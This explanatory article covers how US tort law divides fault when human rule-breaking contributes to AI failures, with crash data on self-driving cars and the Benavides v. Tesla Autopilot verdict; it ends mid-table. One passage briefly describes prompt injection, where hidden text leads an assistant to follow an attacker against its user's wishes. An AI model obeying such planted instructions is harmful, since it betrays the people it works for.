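# Apportioning fault when human rule-breaking triggers an AI failure

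## How the law divides a loss among several people at fault

Tort law is the branch of civil law that lets people who suffer harm claim compensation from whoever caused it. Apportionment means dividing responsibility for one loss among several people, usually in percentages. It comes up often with artificial intelligence (AI) because many AI failures begin with a person breaking a rule, such as a user who ignores the instructions or an attacker who plants text that hijacks an assistant. The people who built and deployed the system might also have been able to make it more resistant to such failures. American courts mostly handle these cases with rules that are older than computers and vary from state to state.

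Suppose an autonomous vehicle (AV), which drives itself without human supervision, stops in its lane for no clear reason. A driver approaching from behind, well over the speed limit, cannot brake in time, hits the AV and breaks a leg. The crash would not have happened if the driver had been traveling at the legal speed, which would have left room to stop, or if the AV had kept moving. Who pays for the driver's injury?

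The crash is hypothetical but not far-fetched. In March 2025 Zoox, Amazon's self-driving unit, recalled 258 vehicles over unexpected hard braking. Claims Journal (2025) reported that the recall followed two rear-end collisions that injured motorcyclists. NHTSA (2025), the federal road-safety regulator, said a motorcyclist rapidly approaching from behind was one of the situations that could trigger the braking. Its investigators eventually found that Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions. These findings do not determine who owes money. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *Self-Driving Vehicles* that NHTSA leaves fault to the states and the courts, and that Congress has passed no liability statute for self-driving cars.

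### Negligence, cause and defect

Negligence is the usual claim after a road accident. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would have taken in the same position. The claimant also has to show that the breach was both a factual and a legal cause of the harm. In an experiment reported in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) taught mock jurors a short test for each kind of cause. The test for factual cause was whether the harm would have happened but for the breach, and the test for legal cause was whether the harm was foreseeable.

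Speeding is easy to prove, but a breach on the AV's side is harder. A car cannot be careless, so the claim must rest on its engineers' carelessness, such as releasing braking software without testing it in fast traffic. If they did that, both breaches pass the but-for test, because removing either the speeding or the AV's stop would have prevented the crash. Each breach therefore caused the whole of the broken leg. Causation alone gives no way to divide the loss, so in practice the division rests on a judgment of how far each party fell short of reasonable care.

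The foreseeability test excludes remote consequences. A rear-end collision is a foreseeable result of a car stopping dead in moving traffic. If a commuter stuck behind the AV missed a train, took the next one and was hurt when it derailed, the stop would still be a but-for cause of the injury, but a court would be very unlikely to call it a legal cause.

Under strict product liability, the claimant must prove that the product had a defect and that the defect caused the harm, but need not prove carelessness. Greenberg Traurig sorts the possible defects in a self-driving car into design (an algorithm that fails to predict what pedestrians do), manufacture (a faulty sensor) and warning (poor disclosure of the conditions the system can handle). The unexplained stop would most likely come under design. A design is defective if it makes the product unreasonably dangerous, and claimants often prove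 this by pointing to a safer design that the maker could feasibly have used.

### From all-or-nothing to percentages

Two centuries ago the rule for such a crash was simple and harsh, and it came from a case with nearly the same facts. In *Butterfield v. Forrester*, a man in Derby who was repairing his house put a pole across part of the road, leaving a way past by another branch of the street. Another man left a public house at eight on an August evening, rode off as fast as his horse could go, hit the pole and fell. A witness said there was still enough light to see the pole from a hundred yards. The rider sued and lost, and in 1809 the King's Bench refused him a new trial.

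Two judges gave different reasons. Bayley thought the accident was entirely the rider's own fault, so there was nothing to divide. Lord Ellenborough, the Chief Justice, allowed a claim only if the obstruction was the defendant's fault and the claimant had taken ordinary care. His test is the one that lasted. Lawyers call it contributory negligence, and it prevents a victim who was even partly at fault from recovering anything.

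Later English courts softened the rule that careless victims recover nothing. The doctrine of last clear chance let them recover if the defendant had the last opportunity to avoid the accident, but it only moved the entire loss from the victim to the defendant.

In *Li v. Yellow Cab Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court of California completely abandoned the old rule that a negligent plaintiff recovers nothing. Nga Li had turned left across three lanes of oncoming traffic, and a taxi going about 30 miles an hour, too fast for that spot, went through a yellow light and hit her car. The trial judge found both drivers negligent, so Li got nothing. The Supreme Court's main argument was that where liability depends on fault, the extent of the fault should govern the extent of the liability. It added that jurors were already ignoring the rule by finding for careless plaintiffs and reducing their damages,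 which apportioned losses roughly and inconsistently across juries.

The court replaced the old rule with comparative negligence, which reduces a victim's compensation by the victim's own share of fault. The defendants objected that California's legislature had written the old rule into its Civil Code in 1872, but the court read the code as leaving judges room to develop the law. They also raised practical objections, which the court accepted in part. Putting a number on someone's negligence is easy in theory but perplexing on hard facts, and it is harder still when there are several wrongdoers, some of whom may be absent from the trial. The court declined to decide how the new rule would apply to multiple parties or wilful misconduct, because Li's case against the taxi company involved neither. These two gaps matter most for AI cases, because a careless user or a hostile attacker often stands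 between the victim and the firm that built the system.

### Extending the rule to defective products

*Li* concerned two careless drivers. A claim against the maker of a faulty product differs because the plaintiff does not have to prove that the maker was careless, and it is not obvious how a jury could compare a driver's conduct with a defect in a door latch.

In *Daly v. General Motors Corp.* (1978), the Supreme Court of California extended comparative fault to strict product liability for future cases, so that a victim's own fault would reduce a claim without defeating it. Kirk Daly had hit a metal divider fence on a Los Angeles freeway in 1970. His Opel spun, the driver's door flew open, and he fell out and died of head injuries. He would probably have had only minor injuries if he had stayed in the car. His family blamed the door latch. The defence brought evidence that he had been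 drunk, had not worn his seat belt and had not locked the door, and the jury found against the family. The court overturned the verdict because the jurors might have treated Daly's own conduct as a complete defence.

Opponents of the extension had argued that fault and defect were too different to compare. The court partly agreed, admitting that nobody in a case like Daly's compares one fault with another and that the process is better described as a fair allocation of the loss. But judges had long reduced the awards of careless seamen who sued over unseaworthy ships, also a form of strict liability, and juries had handled the task. The court added that strict liability had never made manufacturers insurers, because a claimant still had to show a defect and a maker was not liable for uses it could not foresee.

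The objection about incentives is harder to dismiss, because a manufacturer that pays less whenever its customers are careless has less reason to make its product safe. The court replied that a manufacturer cannot count on the victim being at fault, since many victims are blameless and recover in full. That is a good answer for door latches but a weaker one for products whose failures mostly begin with someone misusing them, and some AI systems may turn out to be such products.

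Not every state accepted comparative fault as a defence to strict liability. Connecticut had ruled it out by statute in 1977. The law firm Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer still warns in its chart *Contributory Negligence/Comparative Fault Laws in All 50 States* (2018, last updated June 2026) that some states limit their apportionment rules to negligence and exclude product cases.

### A loss of $100,000

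In a variation on the opening crash, the car in front runs on driver assistance, which, unlike an AV, needs a supervising driver. Its user is watching a film and does nothing when the software brakes for no reason. The victim, who is following too closely in the car behind, suffers a loss of $100,000. A jury assigns 20% of the fault to the victim, 50% to the user and 30% to the system's developer.

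Under contributory negligence, the victim gets nothing, even though the other two parties are together 80% at fault. Under comparative negligence, the victim can claim $80,000 of the $100,000 loss.

A separate rule determines whom the victim can collect from. Under several liability, each wrongdoer pays only their own share, so the user owes $50,000 and the developer $30,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim may collect the whole recoverable sum from any one wrongdoer. That sum is $80,000, which is the $100,000 loss minus the victim's own $20,000 share. The developer may therefore have to pay all $80,000 and then pursue the user for the user's $50,000.

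| Rule between the defendants | Most the victim can demand from the developer | Most the victim can demand from the user |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $80,000 | $80,000 |

The choice of rule hardly matters to the victim if both defendants can pay. If the user has no money, the victim bears the missing $50,000 under the first rule, and the developer bears it under the second. Nguyen and colleagues give an extreme example in which a rich defendant is 1% at fault, a poor defendant 98% and the victim 1%. Under the second rule, the rich defendant can owe $99,000 of a $100,000 loss. They also describe a compromise in which only a defendant with at least 51% of the fault can be liable for the whole loss. On the earlier figures for the user and the developer, neither would reach 51%, so each would owe only their own share.

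### When the victim's share reaches half

Suppose the jury instead assigns 50% of the fault to the victim, 30% to the user and 20% to the developer. Under "pure" comparative negligence, the victim's share is still subtracted, so the victim can claim $50,000 of the $100,000 loss. Even a victim who was 95% at fault could claim $5,000. Most states have chosen a "modified" form, which bars recovery once the victim's share of the fault reaches 50% or 51%, depending on the state. With a 50% bar, the victim in this example gets nothing. With a 51% bar, the victim can still claim $50,000, but would get nothing if found 51% at fault.

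The table applies each rule to the same $100,000 loss. The state counts come from Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's lists and exclude South Dakota, where victims recover only if their own negligence was slight.

| Rule | Where it applies | Victim 20% at fault | Victim 50% at fault | Victim 60% at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | 4 states and Washington, D.C. | $0 | $0 | $0 |
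| Pure comparative | 10 states | $80,000 | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| Modified, 50% bar | 10 states | $80,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Modified, 51% bar | 25 states | $80,000 | $50,000 | $0 |

The case for a bar is the moral argument that a person who was mostly to blame for an accident should not collect from someone who was less to blame. The Supreme Court of California considered that argument in *Li* but chose the pure form. It borrowed the torts scholar William Prosser's point that under a 50% bar, a victim with 49% of the fault recovers 51% of the damages, while a victim with 50% recovers nothing. On the loss above, that one percentage point makes a difference of $51,000. Wisconsin's bar had already led to repeated appeals over whether the two sides' negligence was exactly equal. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, makes the same complaint in The Wall Street Journal's *Comparative-Negligence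 Laws & Car-Accident Claims* (2026), calling it a "knife-edge problem". The problem is serious because no jury can tell 49% of the fault from 50%.

Even so, legislatures have recently been moving towards rules that bar recovery once the victim's share of fault passes a threshold. Florida switched from the pure form to a 51% bar in March 2023, and Louisiana followed for accidents from January 2026. New York kept its pure rule in general but made an exception for car-injury suits begun on or after 26 May 2026, apparently in the hope of lowering insurance premiums (Ferstendig 2026, *New York State Law Digest*). The exception's wording is unclear when there are several defendants. It could bar the claim only if the victim's share exceeds everyone else's combined, or it could bar the claim against each defendant who was less at fault than the victim. On the second reading, the victim in the 50/30/20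 version would lose against both the user and the developer.

So the answer to the opening question depends heavily on where the crash happens. Suppose a jury hears a $100,000 negligence claim and finds the speeding driver 60% at fault and the AV's maker 40%. The driver would collect $40,000 in Los Angeles or Phoenix but nothing in Miami. Self-driving cars now operate in all three cities. In Virginia, the driver would collect nothing even if only 1% at fault. Washington, D.C., is equally strict with drivers, but since 2016 it has applied a 51% bar to pedestrians and cyclists, so a jaywalker hit by an AV there may recover damages where a speeding driver could not.

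### Who broke the rule

The legal effect of breaking a rule depends on who broke it. If the victim did, their share of the fault reduces their compensation, sometimes to nothing. If the user did and someone else was hurt, the user becomes a defendant alongside the developer, and the victim's compensation is not reduced. Often, though, the user is also the victim. Kirk Daly was both the user of the Opel and its victim, so his unfastened seat belt counted against his family's claim.

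The law treats a careless stranger, such as the driver of a third car, the same way as a user when it divides the loss. If a stranger had carried the 50% in the worked example, every dollar figure would be the same. A developer can, however, warn its users, train them or lock them out, while all it can do about strangers is design the system with them in mind.

Deliberate attackers are the hardest to fit into this scheme. The typical attack on an AI system is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the system reads, and the system follows them against its user's wishes. The judges in *Li* leaned towards apportioning fault for every kind of misconduct short of intentional wrongdoing, which excludes these attackers. Attackers are also hard to find, but some statutes still assign them a share of the fault. The Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 431* (2025) requires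 the percentages of fault to cover everyone who contributed to the harm, including people who cannot pay and people who cannot be identified.

The AI system gets no percentage of fault because, as Nguyen and colleagues explain, it is not a legal person and so cannot be a defendant, carry fault or compensate anyone. Responsibility for its failures must fall on the developer, the user or the deployer, which is the firm that puts the system to work. Where developer and deployer are separate companies, they can agree by contract how to share such losses. A 2026 Colorado law on automated decisions sets a default for certain discrimination suits, dividing fault between developers and deployers according to the relative fault of each.

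A California bill bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) lists the bill as passed in October 2025. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant may still present evidence of any other person's comparative fault. In a crash case, a developer can therefore argue that a speeding driver was partly at fault, but not that the car caused the harm by stopping on its own.

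## What crash records show about who broke a rule and who could have avoided the crash

A developer who wants to blame a speeding driver needs evidence of what the driver and the car each did. Crash records are the obvious source, but people who read them use "at fault" to mean at least three things: that someone's vehicle struck the other one, that someone broke a traffic rule, or that someone could have avoided the crash.

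The fact that a car struck another vehicle proves little about who was at fault, as a crash in Phoenix on 16 November 2026 shows. Two robotaxis belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had stopped at an intersection when an oncoming car hit one of them at speed. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* reports that the impact pushed that robotaxi into the other one, in the next lane, and into the vehicle behind.

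Breaking a rule is better evidence of fault, though it may not settle the question. In May 2024 a car ran into the back of a Waymo test vehicle on a Los Angeles freeway, at about 86 miles an hour in a 65 zone by Waymo's account. The highway patrol believed speed was a factor, but the authorities could not say which vehicle was at fault, according to The Machine Record's *A speeding car struck a Waymo vehicle in autonomous mode from behind*. A speed figure alone cannot rule out that someone pulled out in front of the speeding driver and shares the blame.

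Whether someone could have avoided the crash is the hardest of these questions to answer, because it depends on what would have happened if they had acted differently. It is also the closest to the legal test for negligence, since reasonable care sometimes requires more than obeying traffic rules. An AV that stops in its lane for no clear reason and is hit by another vehicle may have broken no rule, but better braking software would have prevented the crash.

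A party who did not create the danger can often still prevent the harm. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own software in their place. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These are a company's simulations of its own product, and no jury would expect a human driver to do as well. But if they are roughly right, proving that one driver broke a rule does not settle whether the other could have avoided the crash.

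### What companies have to report

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes in which an automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Under the current rules, set out in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a vehicle counts as involved in a crash if it hit something. It also counts if its steering, braking or acceleration contributed, or allegedly contributed, to a collision between others.

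For *Assigning blame when robots drive*, Axios reviewed federal data and found at least 16 Waymo collisions in Austin over three months, but found no indication in the records of who was at fault in any of them.

The company writes the account of the crash. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that the agency publishes nearly all the information as companies submit it, and that a company must file whether or not it has verified the facts or agrees with them. Companies have an obvious interest in how these accounts read, but a false or incomplete report can bring a civil penalty of up to $27,874 a day.

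A company may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain (the conditions it is built to drive in), and the crash narrative. Anyone trying to judge whether the car could have avoided the crash would want all three. A redaction in the public file shows only that the company claimed confidentiality; NHTSA has not necessarily ruled on the claim, according to its guide to the data, *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*. Consumer Reports (2026) objected to this arrangement in comments to the agency, arguing that narratives help researchers and the public understand how a crash occurred. Tesla redacts almost everything important, including the narrative, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), a newsletter article based on the federal reports.

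Waymo publishes much more, but its narratives give few details. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces one from Atlanta. At 3:46 one morning in September 2026, a Waymo was stopped at a red light in a left-turn lane when a car moved into the lane behind it and hit it. Waymo doesn't say how fast the other car was going or how long its own car had been stopped. The narrative shows which car hit the other, and the red light explains the stop. When a stop has no such explanation, readers need the missing details, which the company usually has.

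### How often the AV was the main contributor

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, read all of these narratives to learn more from them. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 federal reports covering July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded those that happened off public roads, involved no real crash, happened while a human was driving or had no usable narrative, which left 736.

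For each incident, the researchers coded whether the AV was the striking vehicle and whether it was the primary contributor to the crash. They also asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. They asked this to make the comparison with human drivers fair, because AV companies had to report scrapes that most drivers would not. Two of the three researchers had to agree on a case, and all three discussed it if they did not. They judged 159 incidents, or 22%, to be at least possibly reportable.

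The AV was the striking vehicle in 22 of the 159 crashes and the likely main contributor in 23, or 14% in each case. The totals are nearly identical, but the figures differ greatly between types of crash.

| Type of crash | Crashes | AV was the striking vehicle | AV was likely the main contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-to-rear | 53 | 3 | 7 |
| T-bone | 26 | 4 | 3 |
| Angle | 19 | 6 | 3 |
| Involving a cyclist | 5 | 1 | 3 |
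| All types | 159 | 22 | 23 |

In the front-to-rear crashes, the AV ran into another vehicle three times but was the likely main contributor seven times, so the researchers attributed at least four of these crashes mainly to an AV that was not the striking vehicle. In at least three angle crashes, the AV did the striking but was not the main contributor. Treating the striking vehicle as the responsible one would give the wrong answer in all of these cases.

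The 14% figure is uncertain. Nine of the 23 cases were only "maybe" cases. Nearly all the narratives contained redactions, and all were written by the companies, which probably biases the count in the AVs' favor. The figure also averages over companies with quite different rates: 11% for Waymo and 20% for Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi unit, which stopped driverless operations in 2023.

The study also doesn't estimate how often an AV company might owe money. The researchers looked for the *primary* contributor, but a company can owe part of the loss even when its AV was only a minor contributor.

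### Why rear-end crashes are a large share of a small total

Understanding AI's review covers 78 crashes between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and in which someone was hurt or an airbag went off. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. The Waymo was standing at a stop sign or traffic light in 24 of those 48, moving in 13, yielding in six, and stopped for a passenger in four. In the remaining crash, a fast-moving car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included a Waymo.

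Understanding AI's earlier review, *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault*, found a similar pattern for the previous six months. Of 41 serious crashes involving a driving error, 37 seemed to be mostly or wholly the fault of other drivers. Four more crashes involved no driving error, including three in which a passenger opened a door into a passing bicycle or scooter. Both reviews rely largely on Waymo's own narratives, so they are one careful reader's interpretation of the company's account.

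The share of rear-end collisions, 48 in 78, depends as much on how many other crashes Waymos have as on how often they are hit from behind, so a high share doesn't necessarily mean that they brake unexpectedly. A driver who stops running red lights will have fewer crashes, and rear-end collisions will make up a larger share of the rest, even if that driver is hit from behind no more often than before.

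Waymo's latest figures, which cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, show this happening. The table compares Waymo's injury crashes with the number the company would expect from average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. The totals in the last row are calculated from the crash rates Waymo publishes.

| Injury crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
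|---|---|---|---|
| At intersections, between vehicles | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| All types | about 1,020 | about 180 | −82% |

Rear-end crashes make up about 17% of human drivers' crashes and nearly half of Waymo's, although Waymo has far fewer of them. Their share is larger for Waymo because its intersection crashes have almost disappeared, while its rear-end crashes have only halved.

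That category includes both crashes where the Waymo hit someone and crashes where someone hit the Waymo. Teoh and colleagues separated the two, using data from about 50 million driverless miles through the end of 2024, excluding freeways. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymos struck another car from behind 91% less often than human drivers did. This estimate is based on only two Waymo crashes, but the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, still shows a reduction of 63% to 98%.

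Other drivers ran into the back of Waymos 40% less often than into the back of human-driven cars. The evidence here is weaker because the estimate rests on 13 crashes. The ratio of the two rates is 0.60, with an interval from 0.35 to 1.03. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, so the data are consistent with both a large reduction and no reduction.

The newer figures do not strengthen the case for a reduction in how often Waymos are hit from behind, and a rough calculation weakens it. Every two-vehicle rear-end crash has one striking car and one struck car, so the 169 front-to-rear crashes expected of human drivers should split into about 85 of each. If Waymos almost never strike another car, then they were struck in nearly all of their 88 crashes, which is about the number expected for human drivers. Crashes with three or more vehicles make this calculation less exact, and it covers only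 injury crashes. It does suggest that most of the 48% drop comes from Waymos not running into other vehicles, and that other drivers hit Waymos from behind about as often as they hit anyone else.

About half of the driverless Waymos in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody on board, so no one in those cars could be hurt. Comparing only injury crashes may therefore understate how often people run into Waymos.

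The human benchmark is also lower than the legal standard of a reasonably careful driver because, as Teoh and colleagues point out, it includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. A fleet could be much safer than the average driver and still make a particular stop that no careful driver would have made.

Comparable rates do not exist for other AV companies, because NHTSA does not require anyone to report mileage and only Waymo published mileage data good enough for the study. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said in its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system is not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

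### Stopping in the wrong place

Understanding AI found that when a Waymo contributed to one of the 78 serious crashes, its mistake was almost always excessive caution, such as stopping where it should not have or staying there too long. The only moving Waymo that hit someone and might bear some responsibility struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

One of these stops happened on a rainy morning in October 2025, after a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101, just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. Unable to continue, it stopped in the right lane about 30 meters past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Over the next two minutes and 18 seconds, four vehicles came up the ramp and got around it. Then a Honda SUV tried to do the same and collided with a pickup truck in the next lane. The pickup went through a steel railing and fell more than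 15 feet onto the road below. Two of its passengers complained of back pain but declined to go to hospital.

The Waymo did not collide with anyone, but it stopped on a freeway, which drivers are not supposed to do, least of all just beyond a ramp. Its record is even worse on avoidability, because correct routing would have kept it off the freeway. The SUV driver probably made a mistake too, since four others had managed the same maneuver. The Waymo's stop and the SUV's swerve were both but-for causes of the pickup's fall, and a jury could easily give each side a substantial share of the fault.

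The federal report has less detail. In the copy on the website Platform Aeronaut, *NHTSA SGO crash report*, Waymo lists its car's speed as 0 mph and describes it as "stopped in-lane when a collision occurred" between an SUV and a pickup. That wording is accurate, but it leaves open whether the stop had anything to do with the collision.

This crash cannot appear in Waymo's comparison with human drivers, which covers only surface streets and separately excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo. Waymo has a fair reason for the second exclusion, because police records do not count an untouched vehicle as part of a crash, so including such cases would inflate Waymo's rate relative to the human one. But the exclusion also removes crashes in which an AV does harm by being in the way.

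Some bad stops leave no crash record because other drivers avoid hitting the stopped car. In early March 2026, a passenger in Miami described a Waymo braking hard at the edge of its service area and blocking a highway on-ramp at an angle. It stayed there for 45 minutes while several cars swerved past. A month later, robotaxis from the Chinese service Apollo Go stopped across Wuhan, including on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. Understanding AI had few other details about those crashes because the Chinese government does not release crash data.

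Sudden braking is harder to judge than a long stop. In one crash, a car ran into a Waymo that had stopped, according to the company, because it detected "a potential nearby emergency vehicle", which may not have existed. In another, the Waymo began to move, stopped again and put on its hazard lights, and the company did not explain why. In both crashes, the driver behind hit the Waymo and may well have been following too closely. Whether the Waymo could have avoided the crashes depends on what its sensors detected and how its software interpreted the data. The public reports do not include that information, though a claimant who sued could ask a court to order its release. Regulators can find out more than the public can, as NHTSA did when it concluded that Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions.

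Even a real obstacle does not always justify the braking. In May 2025, a Waymo in Phoenix braked for a cat, hit it anyway, and set off a chain of rear-end collisions. Understanding AI called this the most ambiguous case in its earlier review because the report did not make clear whether the car should have seen the cat sooner and slowed more gently.

At least one driver hit a Waymo that was standing in a San Francisco no-stopping zone. Both sides may have broken a rule, and the Waymo could have stopped somewhere else. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, told Understanding AI that one could ask whether it was legal to stop there, or "would a taxi stop here?" If taxis stop there all day, a jury may find the stop reasonable despite the sign, or may decide that taxi drivers are careless too. Waymo says there are no public data for calculating comparable crash rates for taxis or human ride-hailing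 drivers, so crash statistics can't help answer the second question.

The reverse combination occurred in Palo Alto in December 2025. A Waymo turning right stopped inside a crosswalk to yield to an approaching cyclist. The cyclist entered against a red light, hit the side of the car and went to hospital with minor injuries. The cyclist broke the clearest rule, but the crash might not have happened if the Waymo had kept moving.

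### Insurance claims

Waymo does not publish fault information for its collisions because, it says, fault is a legal determination. It points instead to insurance claims, which are a better indicator of legal fault than crash counts. A driver who runs into a Waymo at a red light has little reason to file a claim against Waymo, so claims should identify the crashes for which someone thinks the company is liable.

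The reinsurer Swiss Re carried out two studies with Waymo. The earlier one covered 3.8 million driverless miles and found 76% fewer property-damage claims than for human drivers, and no bodily-injury claims. The later one covered about 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims. Compared with newer human-driven cars, from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The earlier study evidently found no injury claims because it covered too few miles, since the later one did find some.

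Waymo helped produce both studies and has an interest in the result, but they fit the independent evidence reasonably well. Teoh and colleagues found 81% fewer injury crashes, a somewhat smaller drop than the one in injury claims. One would expect this if other drivers were legally responsible for most of the remaining crashes, although the claims and crash figures cover different miles and count different things.

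Neither a claim nor a settlement establishes who was at fault. Insurers often pay small claims because fighting them would cost more, and they usually settle without admitting fault. Some people with a good case never file a claim. The number of claims also depends on the state's rule on shared fault. Nearly 90% of Waymo's miles have been in California and Arizona, where a driver who was mostly at fault can still recover some damages. Florida's 51% bar prevents such drivers from recovering anything, so Waymo could face fewer claims per mile in Miami without driving any better. Comparing Waymo with human drivers in Miami would remove some of that effect, since the bar protects them too.

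Claims data are least informative about shared fault. Suppose the pickup's passengers on US 101 had claimed against both Waymo and the SUV driver, and both had settled. The insurers might have bargained over how to split the total, but they wouldn't have needed to agree on a percentage of fault or publish one.

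## Misuse by the person operating or using the system

The leading jury verdict that divides fault by percentage in a case where a driver misused an automated system is *Benavides v. Tesla*. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault for a fatal crash to the driver and 33% to Tesla. Tesla has appealed, arguing among other things that a manufacturer should owe nothing when misuse is this serious.

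The misuse defence argues that the harm came from how someone used a product, not from the product itself. Its effect depends on whether the maker should have foreseen the misuse. Under one of the tests Florida courts apply, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it as intended or in a way the maker could reasonably foresee. Foreseeable misuse, which a maker should expect and account for in its design, therefore does not defeat the claim, and the user's carelessness only reduces the maker's share of the fault.

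If the maker had no reason to expect the misuse, it may owe nothing, either because the product was safe enough for every use the maker had to allow for or because the misuse counts as a superseding cause, a later act by someone else that ends an earlier wrongdoer's liability. If the Miami jury's percentages applied to a $100,000 loss and each wrongdoer paid only their own share, the maker would owe $33,000 for foreseeable misuse but might owe nothing for unforeseeable misuse.

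Courts have not drawn the line between the two very clearly. The victims' lawyers in *Benavides* argued that misuse ends liability only when it is "highly unusual, extraordinary, or bizarre". In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) relied on Florida decisions that favored manufacturers. One, *Grieco v. Daiho Sangyo*, concerned the danger of taking intoxicating drugs before driving, which is very different from glancing down at a phone. *Kroon v. Beech Aircraft* helps Tesla more. A pilot had botched his pre-flight check, which is ordinary carelessness, and the court still held that the aircraft's design had not caused the crash. But the victims in *Benavides* also argued that the product had encouraged the carelessness, an argument that does not appear in Tesla's account of *Kroon*.

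### The crash on Card Sound Road

George McGee bought a Tesla Model S partly to help with his commute of about 100 miles between Boca Raton and Key Largo. Its Autopilot feature kept the car in its lane and at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, but a driver had to supervise it. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes the events of the night of 25 April 2019, most of which neither side disputed.

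McGee had Autopilot on along Card Sound Road, an unlit two-lane road where the system limited the car to 45 miles an hour. He pressed the accelerator and took the car up to 62. That overrode that limit and the cruise control's braking, but the car kept steering itself. The dashboard displayed an alert that the cruise control would not brake. About a minute later, he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-intersection and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing next to it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

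McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away, a distance the car would cover in 11 seconds at 62 miles an hour. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it gave no audible warning and never applied its emergency brakes. Autopilot switched itself off, with a visual alert, 1.65 seconds before impact.

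McGee had misused the system before. Autopilot locks out a driver who keeps ignoring its prompts to pay attention, which Tesla calls a "strikeout". McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. He had already had one strikeout on the drive that ended in the crash, and was one chime away from another.

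### Two accounts of the cause

Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the crash. He had told the police that he looked down and ran the stop sign. He knew that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and that stopping at signs was his job. The owner's manual restricted the steering feature to highways and limited-access roads "with a fully attentive driver", and each time he switched it on, he got a message to keep his hands on the wheel. Tesla added that no car on sale in 2019 could have avoided the collision, because emergency braking systems at the time handled vehicles ahead in the same lane, not the side of a parked truck beyond an intersection.

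The victims blamed three features of the design. Autopilot worked on roads it was not meant for, although Cadillac's rival system, Super Cruise, already prevented such use. It checked for hands on the steering wheel, which is a poor indicator of where the driver is looking. It neither braked nor sounded a warning for obstacles it had detected. The victims also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate, partly because of public statements by the company and its chief executive, Elon Musk.

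How fault is divided depends heavily on the period considered. One of the victims' experts agreed that McGee was better placed than Tesla to prevent the crash in the last five seconds. Tesla had the better opportunity over the previous three months, when its system repeatedly recorded McGee's misuse and the company neither retrained him nor significantly restricted his access. Given that record, McGee's lapse on 25 April was not hard to predict, though another driver's first lapse might have been.

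The weak point in the victims' case was factual causation. If Tesla had locked McGee out for a week after three strikeouts, as one expert proposed, he would have been steering for himself and might have left the phone on the floor. Both experts conceded that he might also have reached for it anyway, as many people do in cars without automation. Judge Beth Bloom ruled that the victims did not have to exclude that possibility with certainty, and that a jury could find that a more restrictive system would probably have kept McGee more attentive.

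Bloom also rejected the idea that a driver's admitted fault makes him the only legal cause. Under Florida law, an injury can have several causes, and none has to be the main one. On the warnings, Tesla said everyone knows that driving without looking is dangerous. Bloom thought the relevant danger was trusting Autopilot to prevent a collision. McGee had called it a "copilot". He accepted that he was in command but expected it to intervene if he made a mistake.

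Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, a faculty blog post written as the Benavides trial began, points out that in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury put no blame on Tesla. That driver was also the claimant, whereas Benavides and Angulo were bystanders, so no one could argue to the jury that they had caused their own harm.

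At trial McGee accepted complete responsibility for operating the car but said of Autopilot, "I do feel like it failed me." Insurance Journal reported that the jurors heard three weeks of evidence and reached a verdict in less than a day.

### How $129 million became $42.6 million

Before dividing the fault, the jury valued the victims' losses at $129 million, with $70 million for Angulo's injuries and the remaining $59 million for Benavides's death. McGee had settled with the victims before trial and was not a defendant, but the jury still assigned him a percentage of the fault. Florida has largely replaced joint and several liability with several liability, so Tesla did not owe McGee's share of the losses.

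| | Loss found by the jury | McGee's 67% | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angulo's injuries | $70 million | $46.9 million | $23.1 million |
| Benavides's death | $59 million | $39.5 million | $19.5 million |
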